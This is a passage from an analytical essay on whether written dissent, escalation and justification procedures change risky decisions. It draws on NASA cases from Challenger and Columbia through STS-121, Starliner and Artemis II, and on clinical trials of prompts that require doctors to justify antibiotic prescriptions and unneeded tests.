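McDonald also told the NASA managers that he wouldn't want to be the person explaining this launch to a board of inquiry. He pictured the investigation and would not put his name to the decision, which is how a signature should work under the restraint view. But when a procedure accepts a signature from any of several people, it constrains only the most reluctant of them. The launch needed only one signature from Thiokol, and McDonald's boss was willing to give it.

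The signed fax then made matters worse, because it didn't show that Boisjoly and Thompson still objected. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, saw it at about 5 am and took it to mean that Thiokol had settled its doubts. Hardy hadn't known that the engineers were still opposed either, and told the Rogers Commission that he would have rejected the recommendation if Kilminster had said so. The override had taken place inside Thiokol, during the half hour when the line was muted, so the written record didn't show NASA overriding anyone.

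At about 11:30 pm, before the fax arrived, Mulloy and Reinartz had telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships, which a storm had driven back. NASA would probably lose the parachutes and some other parts. McDonald, who overheard some of the call, remembered Mulloy valuing them at close to a million dollars. The managers also discussed ice at the launch pad, but they did not mention the O-rings.

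Mulloy's reason for the difference was that the weather at sea was outside a written launch criterion, which was only advisory but required a discussion. No criterion covered the temperature of the joint, and he considered that question resolved. So in a single call, two managers passed on the concern that had a written trigger and left out the one that didn't. This is only one call, but it suggests that a specific trigger can lead managers to pass on information they would leave out if they relied on judgement alone.

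| Person | Position | What they knew of Thiokol's objection before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy, Reinartz, Hardy | Managers at Marshall | The 53°F recommendation and its withdrawal |
| Lucas | Director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had objected, and the matter was settled |
| Aldrich | Shuttle programme manager | Nothing |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing |
| Moore | Head of space flight at headquarters | Nothing |

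Challenger lifted off at 11:38 am. A joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

### The launch constraint and its six waivers

NASA's senior managers had also missed an earlier warning. In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a motor from an April flight and found that a primary O-ring had never sealed. Hot gas had reached the secondary ring and eroded it too. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, which NASA's records date to 10 July 1985. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint remained in force until engineers had resolved the problem or could give sufficient reason to think it would not recur on the next flight.

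Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, which launched between 29 July 1985 and 12 January 1986. The damaged ring had come from the joint at the motor's nozzle, and the constraint covered only nozzle joints. Challenger's leak came from a field joint, the kind that connects the motor's segments, for which Marshall's problem report listed no constraint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion calculations had failed for one joint, they were suspect for the other.

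Challenger flew without a seventh waiver. In December 1985 Marshall wanted to clear old problems from its tracking system, and Thiokol proposed closing this one although its engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the Rogers Commission he did it "because I was asked to". The system showed the constraint as closed from 18 December and the whole problem as closed from 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy testified that the closure was a clerical error and that he had rejected Thiokol's request. He also told the commission that an open constraint would not have changed his reaction on the night of the teleconference.

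The waivers involved technical review. Before each flight, Mulloy's staff compared the latest damage with earlier damage and with test results, and for the first of the six they also extended their calculations and relied on a higher-pressure leak test. But Mulloy, who had imposed the constraint, could also lift it, so it wasn't a hard stop. A handwritten note on the Marshall record confirms that the project manager had this power.

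Moore, Aldrich and Thomas knew nothing of the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers. The Rogers Commission complained in one chapter that no system required all levels of management to consider constraints and waivers. In the next chapter, it cited a NASA requirement that constraints go to Aldrich's level. Both statements can be true if nothing enforced the requirement. The shuttle could fly without anyone showing that Aldrich had seen the constraint.

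### Would the senior managers have stopped the launch?

The Rogers Commission held that if the decision-makers had known all the facts, they would have been "highly unlikely" to launch that day. On this reading, Challenger was largely a failure of communication. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarises the charge that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to inform senior officials or reduce the risk promptly.

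Several witnesses supported this. Thomas said that the launch team would have waited if it had known the 53-degree figure. Lucas was certain that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. But they testified a month after seven people had died, and Lucas admitted that he had the benefit of a week of testimony. Hardy's remark during the teleconference is better evidence because he made it before anyone knew the outcome. If NASA's managers would not launch over a contractor's objection, Thiokol had a veto in practice and gave it up by withdrawing its objection.

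Another objection that morning did reach Aldrich, and he launched anyway. Rockwell, the orbiter's manufacturer, worried that ice on the launch tower might damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. At a 9 am meeting, a Rockwell vice president told Aldrich that the company could not assure it was safe to fly. NASA's engineers had calculated that the falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich thought Rockwell was raising a concern, not asking him to halt the launch. The Rogers Commission agreed that Rockwell's position was ambiguous but called the decision to launch questionable. Ice did not cause the accident, but the episode weakens the idea that an objection only had to reach Aldrich to prevent the launch.

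Moore knew even less about Rockwell's position. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, he testified that he knew Rockwell had commented, but not that the comment concerned whether the shuttle was safe to fly. In response to the confusion, Rogers said the process should make people take a stand and keep a record of it.

Headquarters had also received earlier written information about the joint and kept flying. In 1982 engineers reclassified the seal as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, because the secondary ring might not work as a backup. Without a reliable backup, the joint broke NASA's redundancy rule, so the shuttle needed a waiver. A headquarters official signed it in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed headquarters on the whole history of seal erosion. They called the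 lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but recommended in the same document that flights continue. The Rogers Commission judged this history detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

The engineers' case about temperature was also weaker that night than it could have been. The participants looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather, and saw no clear pattern. When the flights without damage are included, three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had trouble, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If Reinartz had passed everything on, Aldrich would have heard that some engineers were worried, that their data were inconclusive and that their company now favoured launching. He might have stopped the countdown to find out more. The commission's "highly unlikely" is too confident. In its formal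 findings, the commission said more cautiously that if the doubts had been clearly stated in the readiness process, it seemed likely that the launch "might not have occurred when it did".

### Vaughan and the rules that accepted the damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She had expected to find that managers broke rules to keep to a schedule, but concluded that they had largely followed them, and that the damage had become acceptable under the rules and the engineering judgements made under them. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers see something that the design doesn't allow, analyse it, decide that it is tolerable and record the decision. The next time it happens, they compare it with that record instead of the original design.

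The O-rings fit this description. The designers expected no erosion. By 1984 engineers had calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so they approved further flights on a margin of less than 6%. The ring that led to the constraint had lost 0.171 inches. Engineers decided that it must have been faulty from the start and that the leak test had been too weak to catch the fault, so they relied on a stronger test and flights continued. Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, since each safe landing made the next flight look less risky.

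A written reporting procedure can also fail when people come to treat a fault as normal. NASA required its projects to log each flight anomaly and submit it through Aldrich's office. Aldrich discovered after the accident that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the project had not reported it through this system. Warnings that were passed up lost detail. After the cold launch of January 1985, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis that identified low temperature as a concern to Marshall's shuttle office. The version for headquarters was a one-page chart that described the risk as acceptable and left out temperature.

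Much of the testimony supports Vaughan. Even the Rogers Commission accepted that NASA had followed its readiness process "in a procedural sense". Mulloy pointed out that no launch criterion had been violated and that he had needed no waiver that night. Lucas said that telling Aldrich or Moore was "not the reporting channel", and NASA's organisation chart supports him. Reinartz reported directly to Aldrich on shuttle business, and Lucas, who ran the centre where Reinartz worked, was not in that reporting line.

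But no rule stopped Lucas from mentioning the seals, and he talked to both Moore and Aldrich before the launch without doing so. Naming one person who must report a problem can give everyone else a reason not to report it. It can also reassure the objector. McDonald did not go to Aldrich or Moore himself because he was "absolutely positive" that the concern had reached them through the usual reviews.

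Vaughan's account is less convincing where someone had to escalate a problem. Mulloy's constraint should have gone to Aldrich's level but didn't. Aldrich testified that programme requirements also called for critical problems to come to him, and through him to Moore. Lovingood worked in the same office as Reinartz, under the same rules and with the same history of accepted erosion, and still thought Aldrich should know. The culture made it easy for Reinartz to stay silent, but he could have chosen to tell Aldrich.

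A stricter written escalation procedure would probably have delayed Challenger if it had covered objections that a company later withdrew. Reinartz would have had to send Aldrich the 53-degree chart that night, with the names of the engineers who still stood by it. If the procedure had forwarded only the contractor's final position, Aldrich would have received Kilminster's fax instead. Neither rule would have fixed the joint. NASA would have waited for a warmer day and flown again with a seal whose problems it had come to accept.

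The Rogers Commission noted with surprise that nobody had thought to invite safety staff to the teleconference before Challenger's launch. It recommended a safety office reporting directly to NASA's administrator, a policy on who may impose and remove launch constraints, and recordings of readiness reviews and mission management meetings. These measures dealt mainly with formal launch decisions. Seventeen years later, during Columbia's final flight, NASA's engineers needed their managers to do something simpler, which was to obtain a photograph of the shuttle.

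### The images of Columbia's wing

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not see what damage it had done. Images from military satellites or telescopes might have shown the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, traced three separate requests for such images.

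Bob Page, who led the group analysing the launch film, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, on 17 January. On 21 January Bob White, a manager at a contractor, phoned Lambert Austin, a NASA manager in Houston. The same day Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed a manager in the engineering department to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" an outside agency for help.

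Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department on 22 January about getting images. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard and tried to find out who needed them. She asked several managers, none of whom had a requirement for the images, but she did not ask the team assessing the damage. NASA withdrew the request that day. A NASA official then wrote to the military that the foam was not considered a major problem, and that future requests should come through official channels.

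The official channel for a request ran from the engineers supporting the mission to Ham's team and then to flight controllers. Rocha had gone through the engineering department instead, so his request looked to managers like something engineers would like to have, not something the mission needed. In Challenger's case, the problem was that managers could decline to use a written route, while Columbia's managers took the lack of a properly routed request to mean that there was no need.

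When Rocha learned that the shuttle programme would not request images, he wrote an email calling this the "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible) answer". In it he cited NASA's safety posters, which urged staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the message and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

His team then had to estimate the damage without pictures. Its members understood that they could get images only by showing a mandatory need, which they could hardly do without knowing how bad the damage was. The investigation board noted that, as with Challenger, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. On 24 January an engineering manager summarised the team's work for Ham's meeting but gave little idea of how uncertain the analysis was, and the managers concluded that the foam posed no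 danger to the flight. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

NASA had also come to treat foam loss as normal. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the orbiter, but it had done so on many flights, and managers had come to see the damage as a repair job between missions. In October 2002 a piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers chose not to class the strike as an in-flight anomaly and let the next shuttle fly before anyone had corrected the cause. Vaughan, who worked with the investigation board, saw the same pattern she had described at Marshall.

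A rule requiring Ham to answer any request from the damage team in writing, with reasons, would have corrected her mistake about who wanted the images, but it might not have changed her answer. An engineer whom managers considered an expert on the shuttle's tiles had been assuring them that foam could not do serious harm, and the programme was under pressure to launch a section of the space station by February 2004. Rocha also had no power to insist, a weakness NASA later tried to address by creating its technical authorities.

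The answer would also have had to come quickly. A NASA study for the investigation board found that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have been able to rescue the crew, at considerable risk, if managers had established before the seventh day of the flight that the damage was potentially catastrophic. Page made his request on the second day. On the seventh, 22 January, NASA withdrew the request and Rocha wrote the email that he didn't send.

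## Whether a recorded dissent stops a launch: NASA since 2003

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia wanted to take decisions about technical requirements away from managers with a launch date to meet. Hyde and colleagues quote its recommendation that NASA set up an independent engineering authority, responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them". Headquarters was to fund this authority directly and give it no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under this arrangement, Mulloy would have needed someone else's permission for the six waivers he issued before the Challenger accident.

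NASA first proposed a system like the US Navy's submarine safety programme, with specialists who held technical warrants and did not depend on projects for authority or money. It later moved to a system closer to existing practice at its Goddard centre, where project managers, engineers and safety staff are supposed to balance one another. The engineers and safety staff kept their own funding and reporting lines.

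### What a technical authority can block

A technical authority has the most power when a manager wants to break a rule. NASA's *Technical Authority* (2007), a set of training slides, gives the example of a pressurised tank. An agency standard sets a minimum safety factor, and the project adds extra margin. The project can later drop that margin on its own, but it needs a technical authority's approval to go below the agency's minimum. If the authority refuses, the manager can comply, withdraw the request or take the dispute to a higher level.

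Many disputed decisions break no requirement, and in those cases the technical authority can only argue and, if that fails, dissent. NASA wanted disputes resolved first whenever possible, but it told staff in the same slides that a manager could "proceed at risk" while higher levels were still considering the dissent, as long as the next level up in both chains knew about it. Proceeding at risk makes sense for some design choices because a later ruling can reverse them, but it can't reverse a launch.

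NASA's chief of safety came closest to having a veto, with the power to suspend any operation in "an extreme case" of unacceptable risk.

### The route for a formal dissent

Anyone on a team may enter a formal dissent, including people with no technical authority. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s*, guidance on the same project rules, the two sides write a joint memo once the objector has asked for a review. The memo gives the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. A representative of each view approves the memo, which goes to the next level of management. The level above that also learns of the dispute, so that it can step in or prepare for an appeal.

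If there is no time for a memo, the two sides present the case orally and write it up afterwards. Management sends its written decision to the dissenter and keeps a copy in the project's records. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal level by level, up to the Administrator, who runs the agency.

A memo of this kind would be harder to mistake for agreement than Thiokol's fax before Challenger. NASA also meant it to help resolve disputes. It said other programmes had found that writing a dispute down made it less personal and in many cases settled it before it went higher, but it gave no figures. If the claim is right, much of the procedure's effect occurs at low levels, and a count of the dissents that reached the Administrator would miss it.

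NASA's governance handbook (2020), which gave formal dissent its present name, requires managers who reject a dissent to explain their decision to the dissenter and to the levels above. The dissenter, however, needs a clear and sound rationale, and "vague or unyielding opposition" does not qualify. That standard is reasonable for most disputes, but it is hard to meet for an engineer whose complaint is that nobody has collected the data, as Rocha's was when he asked for pictures of Columbia's wing.

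### Two no-go votes in 2006

In July 2005, on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, a one-pound piece of foam broke off Discovery's fuel tank. NASA removed the foam ramps that had shed it. That left 37 smaller ones, called ice-frost ramps, which covered metal brackets on the tank to keep ice from forming. A new design for these did worse than the old one in wind tunnel tests, so NASA decided to fly the old ramps on Discovery's next mission, STS-121, and a few flights after that.

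The largest piece known to have come off an ice-frost ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that computer models suggested pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, at the worst time and place, cause catastrophic damage. NASA's engineers rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", meaning such damage was likely over about 100 flights with this design. No shuttle had ever flown with a system formally rated as an unacceptable risk.

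Wayne Hale, by then the shuttle programme's manager, wanted the high rating because it meant the decision would not be his. In NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), he said that a programme manager should not accept such a risk alone. The rating required the Administrator, Michael Griffin, to decide, and would have done so even if no engineer had filed a complaint. Before Challenger, O-ring erosion had never received the label that would have escalated it in this way.

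After a two-day review in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its chief of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching STS-121. Both crossed out the words of concurrence on the flight certificate and wrote in their own. Harwood (2006) reported in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* that Scolese remained "no go based upon potential loss of vehicle" and that both men added that they did not intend to appeal. Propulsion engineers from three NASA centres also called the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

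Scolese thought NASA should fix the ramps before flying. O'Connor feared that NASA could lose the shuttle if foam made a hole that could not be repaired. But the astronauts could take refuge on the space station, so he did not think the risk to them was unacceptable. He told reporters that the risk to the shuttle was "just barely" in the unacceptable range, and that he had voted no-go to make sure the decision went to the highest level.

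Griffin doubted the rating because shuttles had flown 114 times with these ramps, and the ramps had not caused either of the two losses. He also relied on the rescue plan. The station could support a stranded crew for about 82 days, and Atlantis could launch about 41 days after NASA called for it. Finally, the shuttle was due to retire in 2010, and he didn't want a cautious delay in 2006 to leave NASA rushing through six station flights in the final year.

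The record of 114 flights without the ramps destroying a shuttle is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a 1% risk per flight would still leave about a 32% chance of such a record. At that risk, the chance of at least one loss is 63% over 100 flights but only 15% over the 16 that Griffin had in mind. The engineers could therefore fairly call the damage probable over 100 flights even though Griffin could fairly deny that it was probable before 2010.

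The rescue plan had a weakness because Atlantis, the rescue shuttle, would have launched with the same kind of ramps. O'Connor agreed that sending it would have been a difficult decision.

Griffin did not regard the two votes as a veto. He said that "advisors advise" and the Administrator has to decide, and that NASA would not need an Administrator if it flew only when everyone agreed. A dissent normally went to another review at a higher level. Griffin had attended this review himself and accepted the risk there, in front of the objectors, so they had nobody left to appeal to inside NASA.

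The objection reached Griffin, who was the right person to hear it, and he overrode it even though it came from senior people he respected. That counts against the idea that managers go ahead only because they haven't heard the bad news. But it was a mild test, because both objectors considered the crew acceptably safe and neither wanted to take the matter further. Griffin said that without the station as a refuge, he would have had to think harder about putting a crew on board. Discovery flew in July and landed safely, which was likely by either side's estimate.

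The Los Angeles Times article *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* called the decision unprecedented. When a reporter asked at the briefing how often NASA had gone ahead against no-go recommendations, Hale remembered at least one earlier review in which a subsystem manager had recommended standing down. Such recollections cannot replace a count of dissents and their outcomes.

### The valve that delayed a launch in 2009

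In November 2008 a valve that regulated hydrogen flow on Endeavour malfunctioned during launch, and inspectors later found that a fragment had snapped off. A loose fragment might rupture a hydrogen line on another flight. Only 12 certified valves existed and nobody had made them for years, so NASA could not buy new ones. Discovery was due to launch on the next mission, STS-119, on 19 February 2009.

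*Getting to “Yes”* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) describes three launch reviews. At the first, on 3 February, engineering and safety staff said they didn't understand the problem well enough, and NASA soon moved the launch to 22 February. The second, on 20 February, lasted nearly 14 hours, and several participants had come intending to dissent. The shuttle programme recommended accepting the risks and flying with the valves already installed, according to NASASpaceflight's *STS-119* (2009).

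During the meeting, Gene Grush took a phone call and learned that a test had used particles softer than the real fragments would be. He had to tell more than a hundred people that a reassuring result was no longer conservative.

Near the end of the review, its chair, Bill Gerstenmaier, described how a delay would affect the space station and the shuttle schedule. A few people took this as pressure to approve the flight, and others thought he was only giving background. He then gave the groups forty minutes to confer and polled them. Engineering, safety and some centre directors said no-go, and NASA postponed the launch. Afterwards Gerstenmaier told SpaceNews that schedule pressure had not driven the managers.

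Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers had used a similar break to overrule their engineers. In 2009 the engineers and safety staff answered the chairman themselves.

NASA used the extra time to find a better way to inspect the valves. Inspectors had been unable to see small cracks in a valve without polishing it, and polishing voided its certification. Charles Bryson, an engineer at Marshall, tried an electrical probe that others had dismissed as too large. It worked on unpolished valves, so engineers could screen out those with dangerous cracks. The third review approved the flight on 6 March, and Discovery launched safely on 15 March, after a delay for an unrelated leak.

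This is good evidence for the restraint view. Griffin had shown in 2006 that superiors could override a no-go vote from engineering and safety, but this time the vote was enough. The objectors also prevailed before anyone had made a decision they could dissent from.

The delay caused little disruption, though. Managers had hoped to launch before mid-March to stay clear of a Russian crew flight on the 26th, and they still did. The objectors in 2009 asked for a few weeks of tests, whereas those in 2006 wanted a redesign that nobody had yet made work. The danger was also different, since a hydrogen line rupture during the climb to orbit in 2009 would have left the crew no chance to shelter on the station. Kohut and Cohen wrote in NASA's own magazine about a case they thought showed the process working, so we can't tell from their article how often it works.

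### Starliner and the missing decision

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and Starliner could dock only after four recovered. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should go home in Starliner or wait for a Crew Dragon capsule from SpaceX, Boeing's competitor.

On 24 August NASA polled the station and commercial crew programmes, flight operations, four centre directors and all three technical authorities, among others. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA: Starliner Will Return Empty* (2024) reported that they agreed unanimously to bring the capsule back without its crew. NASA gave "lack of expert concurrence" as one reason, which supports the veto view because the managers treated the experts' agreement as necessary. The decision was still close, since Ken Bowersox, the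 senior official for space operations, had thought until about a week earlier that engineers might find the answers in time.

Rumours of formal dissents circulated that summer. Officials replied that NASA had not yet reached a consensus, so there was nothing to dissent from, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). This is consistent with NASA's rules, since Hyde and colleagues list an existing decision among the conditions for a formal dissent. NASA also said that the final review was the place to present and reconcile any dissents. As a result, people argued for eleven weeks before there was a decision they could formally dissent from.

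An investigation team appointed by NASA later interviewed 66 people about those weeks, and Roberto (2026) quotes its findings in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*. Many people thought the leaders of NASA's commercial crew programme and Boeing had decided to return the crew in Starliner before hearing all the views. One interviewee recalled others asking, "Why bother?" Some, including the technical authorities, felt that managers undervalued or ignored their input, and further data analysis before the final decision required "governance intervention".

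The Space Review's *We failed them* reported that some interviewees felt NASA had to show that Boeing's capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Engineers had complained of the same reversal before both shuttle accidents. In September 2024 Steve Stich, the programme's manager, denied that there had been a "yelling screaming kind of meeting", but an interviewee later told the investigators that "there was yelling in meetings".

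These are recollections, and the objectors eventually prevailed, but the accounts show that independent funding and a separate reporting line did not guarantee the technical authorities a fair hearing. NASA's outside safety panel blamed part of the confusion on the agency's failure to declare a mishap after docking. According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, a declaration would have given NASA's safety office responsibility for the investigation. Without one, it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could decide.

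The June launch is worse evidence for NASA's procedures than the argument over the return, which ended in August with Wilmore and Williams kept off Starliner. The same procedures had let them board even though thrusters had failed on both of its earlier flights without a crew, and tests before the first of those flights had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification allowed. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the heat problem, and the investigators concluded that it had in effect "mischaracterized" how severe the risk was.

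### Outside critics and the Artemis II heat shield

Some critics of Artemis II, NASA's first crewed flight around the Moon in more than fifty years, could not formally dissent because they no longer worked at NASA. On an earlier uncrewed test flight, the Orion capsule's heat shield had unexpectedly lost charred material during re-entry. NASA (2024) announced that it would fly Artemis II with the shield already attached. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that replacing the shield would have added long delays to a programme that was already late, so NASA changed the return path to expose the shield to less heat.

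In January 2026 Jared Isaacman, the new Administrator, held a half-day review and invited two former astronauts, Charles Camarda and Danny Olivas. Berger (2026), in *Is Orion’s heat shield really safe?*, reported that Isaacman left with "full confidence" in the shield. He seems to have been confident beforehand, because he told the meeting at the outset that he accepted the plan to fly, according to an account reproduced in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*.

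The ritual view fits this meeting better than any of the others, because Isaacman, who was in charge, announced the answer before the discussion. In his defence, he had already gone over the data with NASA's engineers, and he hoped that meeting the critics would ease their concerns. The meeting had mixed success. KQ2 reported that Olivas, who had served on a review team appointed by NASA, told an interviewer that month that this was "a deviant heat shield", but also that NASA understood the problem. According to Behind the Black's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*, Camarda was still outraged and saw the same habits of reasoning that had preceded both shuttle accidents.

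Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026. A successful flight could not settle the argument. One critic had told Scientific American beforehand that he expected the flight to succeed because he did not put the risk above 50%, but that he still considered the risk too serious to dismiss.

### Schedules, politics and money

| Case | Who objected | What delay or refusal threatened | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
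| STS-121, 2006 | Chief engineer, chief of safety and some propulsion engineers | Finishing the space station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010 | Launched |
| STS-119, 2009 | Engineering, safety and some centre directors | The order of later station flights | Postponed by about three weeks |
| Starliner's return, 2024 | Technical authorities and others at NASA | Boeing's capsule and NASA's wish for two suppliers | Crew stayed on the station |
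| Artemis II, 2026 | Outside experts, including a former astronaut | A lunar programme already behind schedule | Launched, with a changed return path |

Both launches were under schedule pressure, but STS-121 also faced a political deadline because the president's budget would not pay for shuttle flights after 2010. Griffin called schedule pressure "a fact of life" and openly treated it as a reason to launch. NASA had no sales to lose in either case.

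Starliner comes closest to commercial pressure in the ordinary sense. Boeing had a fixed-price contract and had already spent $1.6 billion of its own money on overruns. NASA wanted two companies that could carry astronauts so that it would not depend on one, and it later quoted Isaacman as saying that NASA had let this aim influence engineering and operational decisions. More than 30 launch attempts had also produced what he called "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Central Florida Public Media, *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission*, 2026). The programme spent 41 of the 60 months before the flight within six months of a planned launch date.

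But NASA, not Boeing, made the final decision about the crew, and it could send the astronauts home with SpaceX. Boeing had the most money at stake, so in the earlier inequality *G* was large for Boeing and smaller for NASA. A company deciding whether to release its own product has its own money at stake, so its managers would probably find a no-go harder to accept than NASA did in August 2024.

### How an independent authority can wear out

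Leveson, Dulac and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2005) tried to work out whether NASA's technical authority would last. *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* covers the original version, with its warrant holders. They built a system-dynamics model, a set of equations in which quantities affect one another over time. The variables included the launch rate, the ageing of the shuttle, the resources and skills of safety staff, learning from incidents, management's sense of success, and the authority's credibility.

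The group ran the model 200 times, varying the settings for the technical authority by up to 30% in either direction. In about three quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk down for a long time, but its influence slowly declined because a series of safe flights made safety look like a solved problem and drew resources elsewhere. In the other runs, the authority gained influence quickly and then collapsed. Risk then rose fast and accidents followed. These proportions are not odds for the real NASA, since they depend on the equations and the range of settings the group chose, and the model is more useful for showing how safe flights can weaken the authority that helped to keep them safe.

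In the model, the number of incidents still under investigation was an earlier sign of rising risk than the number of waivers. Waivers had seemed a natural warning sign because an authority that is losing its influence will allow more exceptions. They did accumulate, but the increase became noticeable only when risk was already climbing fast.

Starliner suggests how that number could also be misleading. Isaacman said that the investigations after its first two flights often stopped short of the direct cause, and either applied a fix or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly. Each time NASA closed such a case, the number of open investigations fell, but the thrusters were no safer.

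## Whether having to write a justification changes the choice: trials and experiments

NASA's disputed launches are too few and too different from one another to show how much a written procedure affected the decisions. Medical researchers can test this kind of effect more directly, because a clinic's software can prompt some doctors but not others to give a reason for an order, and record what both groups order.

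### A reason in the patient's record

The best-known trial examined antibiotic prescribing for colds, bronchitis and influenza, which are mostly viral and not cured by antibiotics. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, recruited 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. For 18 months they tested three interventions, alone or in combination, against a control group. In one, the software suggested other treatments. In another, a monthly email compared each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescriptions with the lowest rates among their peers.

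The third intervention, accountable justification, resembles a written escalation procedure, except that nobody else had to approve the prescription. A clinician who ordered an antibiotic against the guidance had to type a reason, which colleagues could read in the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, the software entered "No justification given".

Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control group, which had the same training in the guidelines as the others. It fell significantly further among clinicians who had to give reasons and among those who received the emails, but not among those who only saw suggested alternatives. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report from an infectious disease research centre, puts the rate at the end of the interventions at 6.1% for the justification group and 14.2% for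 the controls. So having to write a reason can change clinicians' choices even when nobody can veto them, at least among clinicians who have volunteered for a study.

Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the clinicians for another year after the prompts stopped. The justification group's rate rose to 10.2% while the control group's fell to 11.8%, and the difference was no longer significant. Among clinicians who had received the emails, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and was still significantly below the controls'. The researchers suggested that clinicians soon notice when a prompt disappears, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image.

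The improvement didn't last, which suggests that typing a reason hadn't convinced clinicians that these antibiotics were useless. The prompt seems to have worked mainly by making an unjustified prescription embarrassing. In terms of *G* > *pL*, it raised *L* and left *p* roughly unchanged. An organisation can accept this if it keeps the rule permanently in force, but it shouldn't expect the habit to survive an exemption.

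In an earlier pilot of the same three interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* found no significant link between any of them and antibiotic prescribing for illnesses that don't call for it. The rate of such prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole pilot, which left little room for any one intervention to lower it further.

### Better decisions or better paperwork

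Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, tried the method on tests that older patients probably don't need. They studied 371 clinicians at 60 practices in and around Chicago for 18 months. All the practices got a short online course, and half also got alerts, which appeared when a clinician ordered a PSA test (a blood test for prostate cancer) for a man over 75, or a urine test for an older woman with no specific reason on file. The alerts described the possible harms and prompted the clinician for a justification. One included a warning that, if the clinician gave no justification, "the unnecessary test will be noted on the health record", according to HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests*.

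PSA testing fell from 32.0 to 28.5 per 100 men in the practices with alerts and rose from 28.2 to 32.4 in the others. After adjustment, the alerts reduced testing by 8.7 men per 100 relative to the other practices.

The urine result is harder to interpret. Among women who had a urine test, the share with no recorded reason fell by 5.5 percentage points more in the practices with alerts. A doctor can lower that share by ordering fewer tests, or by ordering the same tests and recording a reason for each. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two. Total urinalyses also fell, by 1.0 per 100 women, so some of the change probably came from ordering fewer tests, but some may have come only from recording more reasons, as the ritual view would predict.

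The alerts for a third problem, overtreatment of diabetes, did not require a written reason and had the smallest effect, 1.4 per 100 patients. The lack of a justification may not explain the smaller effect, because taking a patient off a drug is a bigger step than not ordering a test, and overtreatment was less common to begin with. The trial also can't separate the effect of the justification from that of the warnings about harm or the messages about what colleagues do. Persell and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which similar alerts with only a recommendation did not significantly reduce overuse, but also a non-randomised study at veterans' clinics in Los Angeles in which a recommendation alone did reduce PSA testing.

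The effects again depended partly on the alerts staying on. In the year after Persell's group switched them off, PSA testing rose again in the practices that had lost them, but the improvement in urine testing lasted, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). Doctors may have changed their minds about urine tests, and they may also have learned to record a reason and kept doing it.

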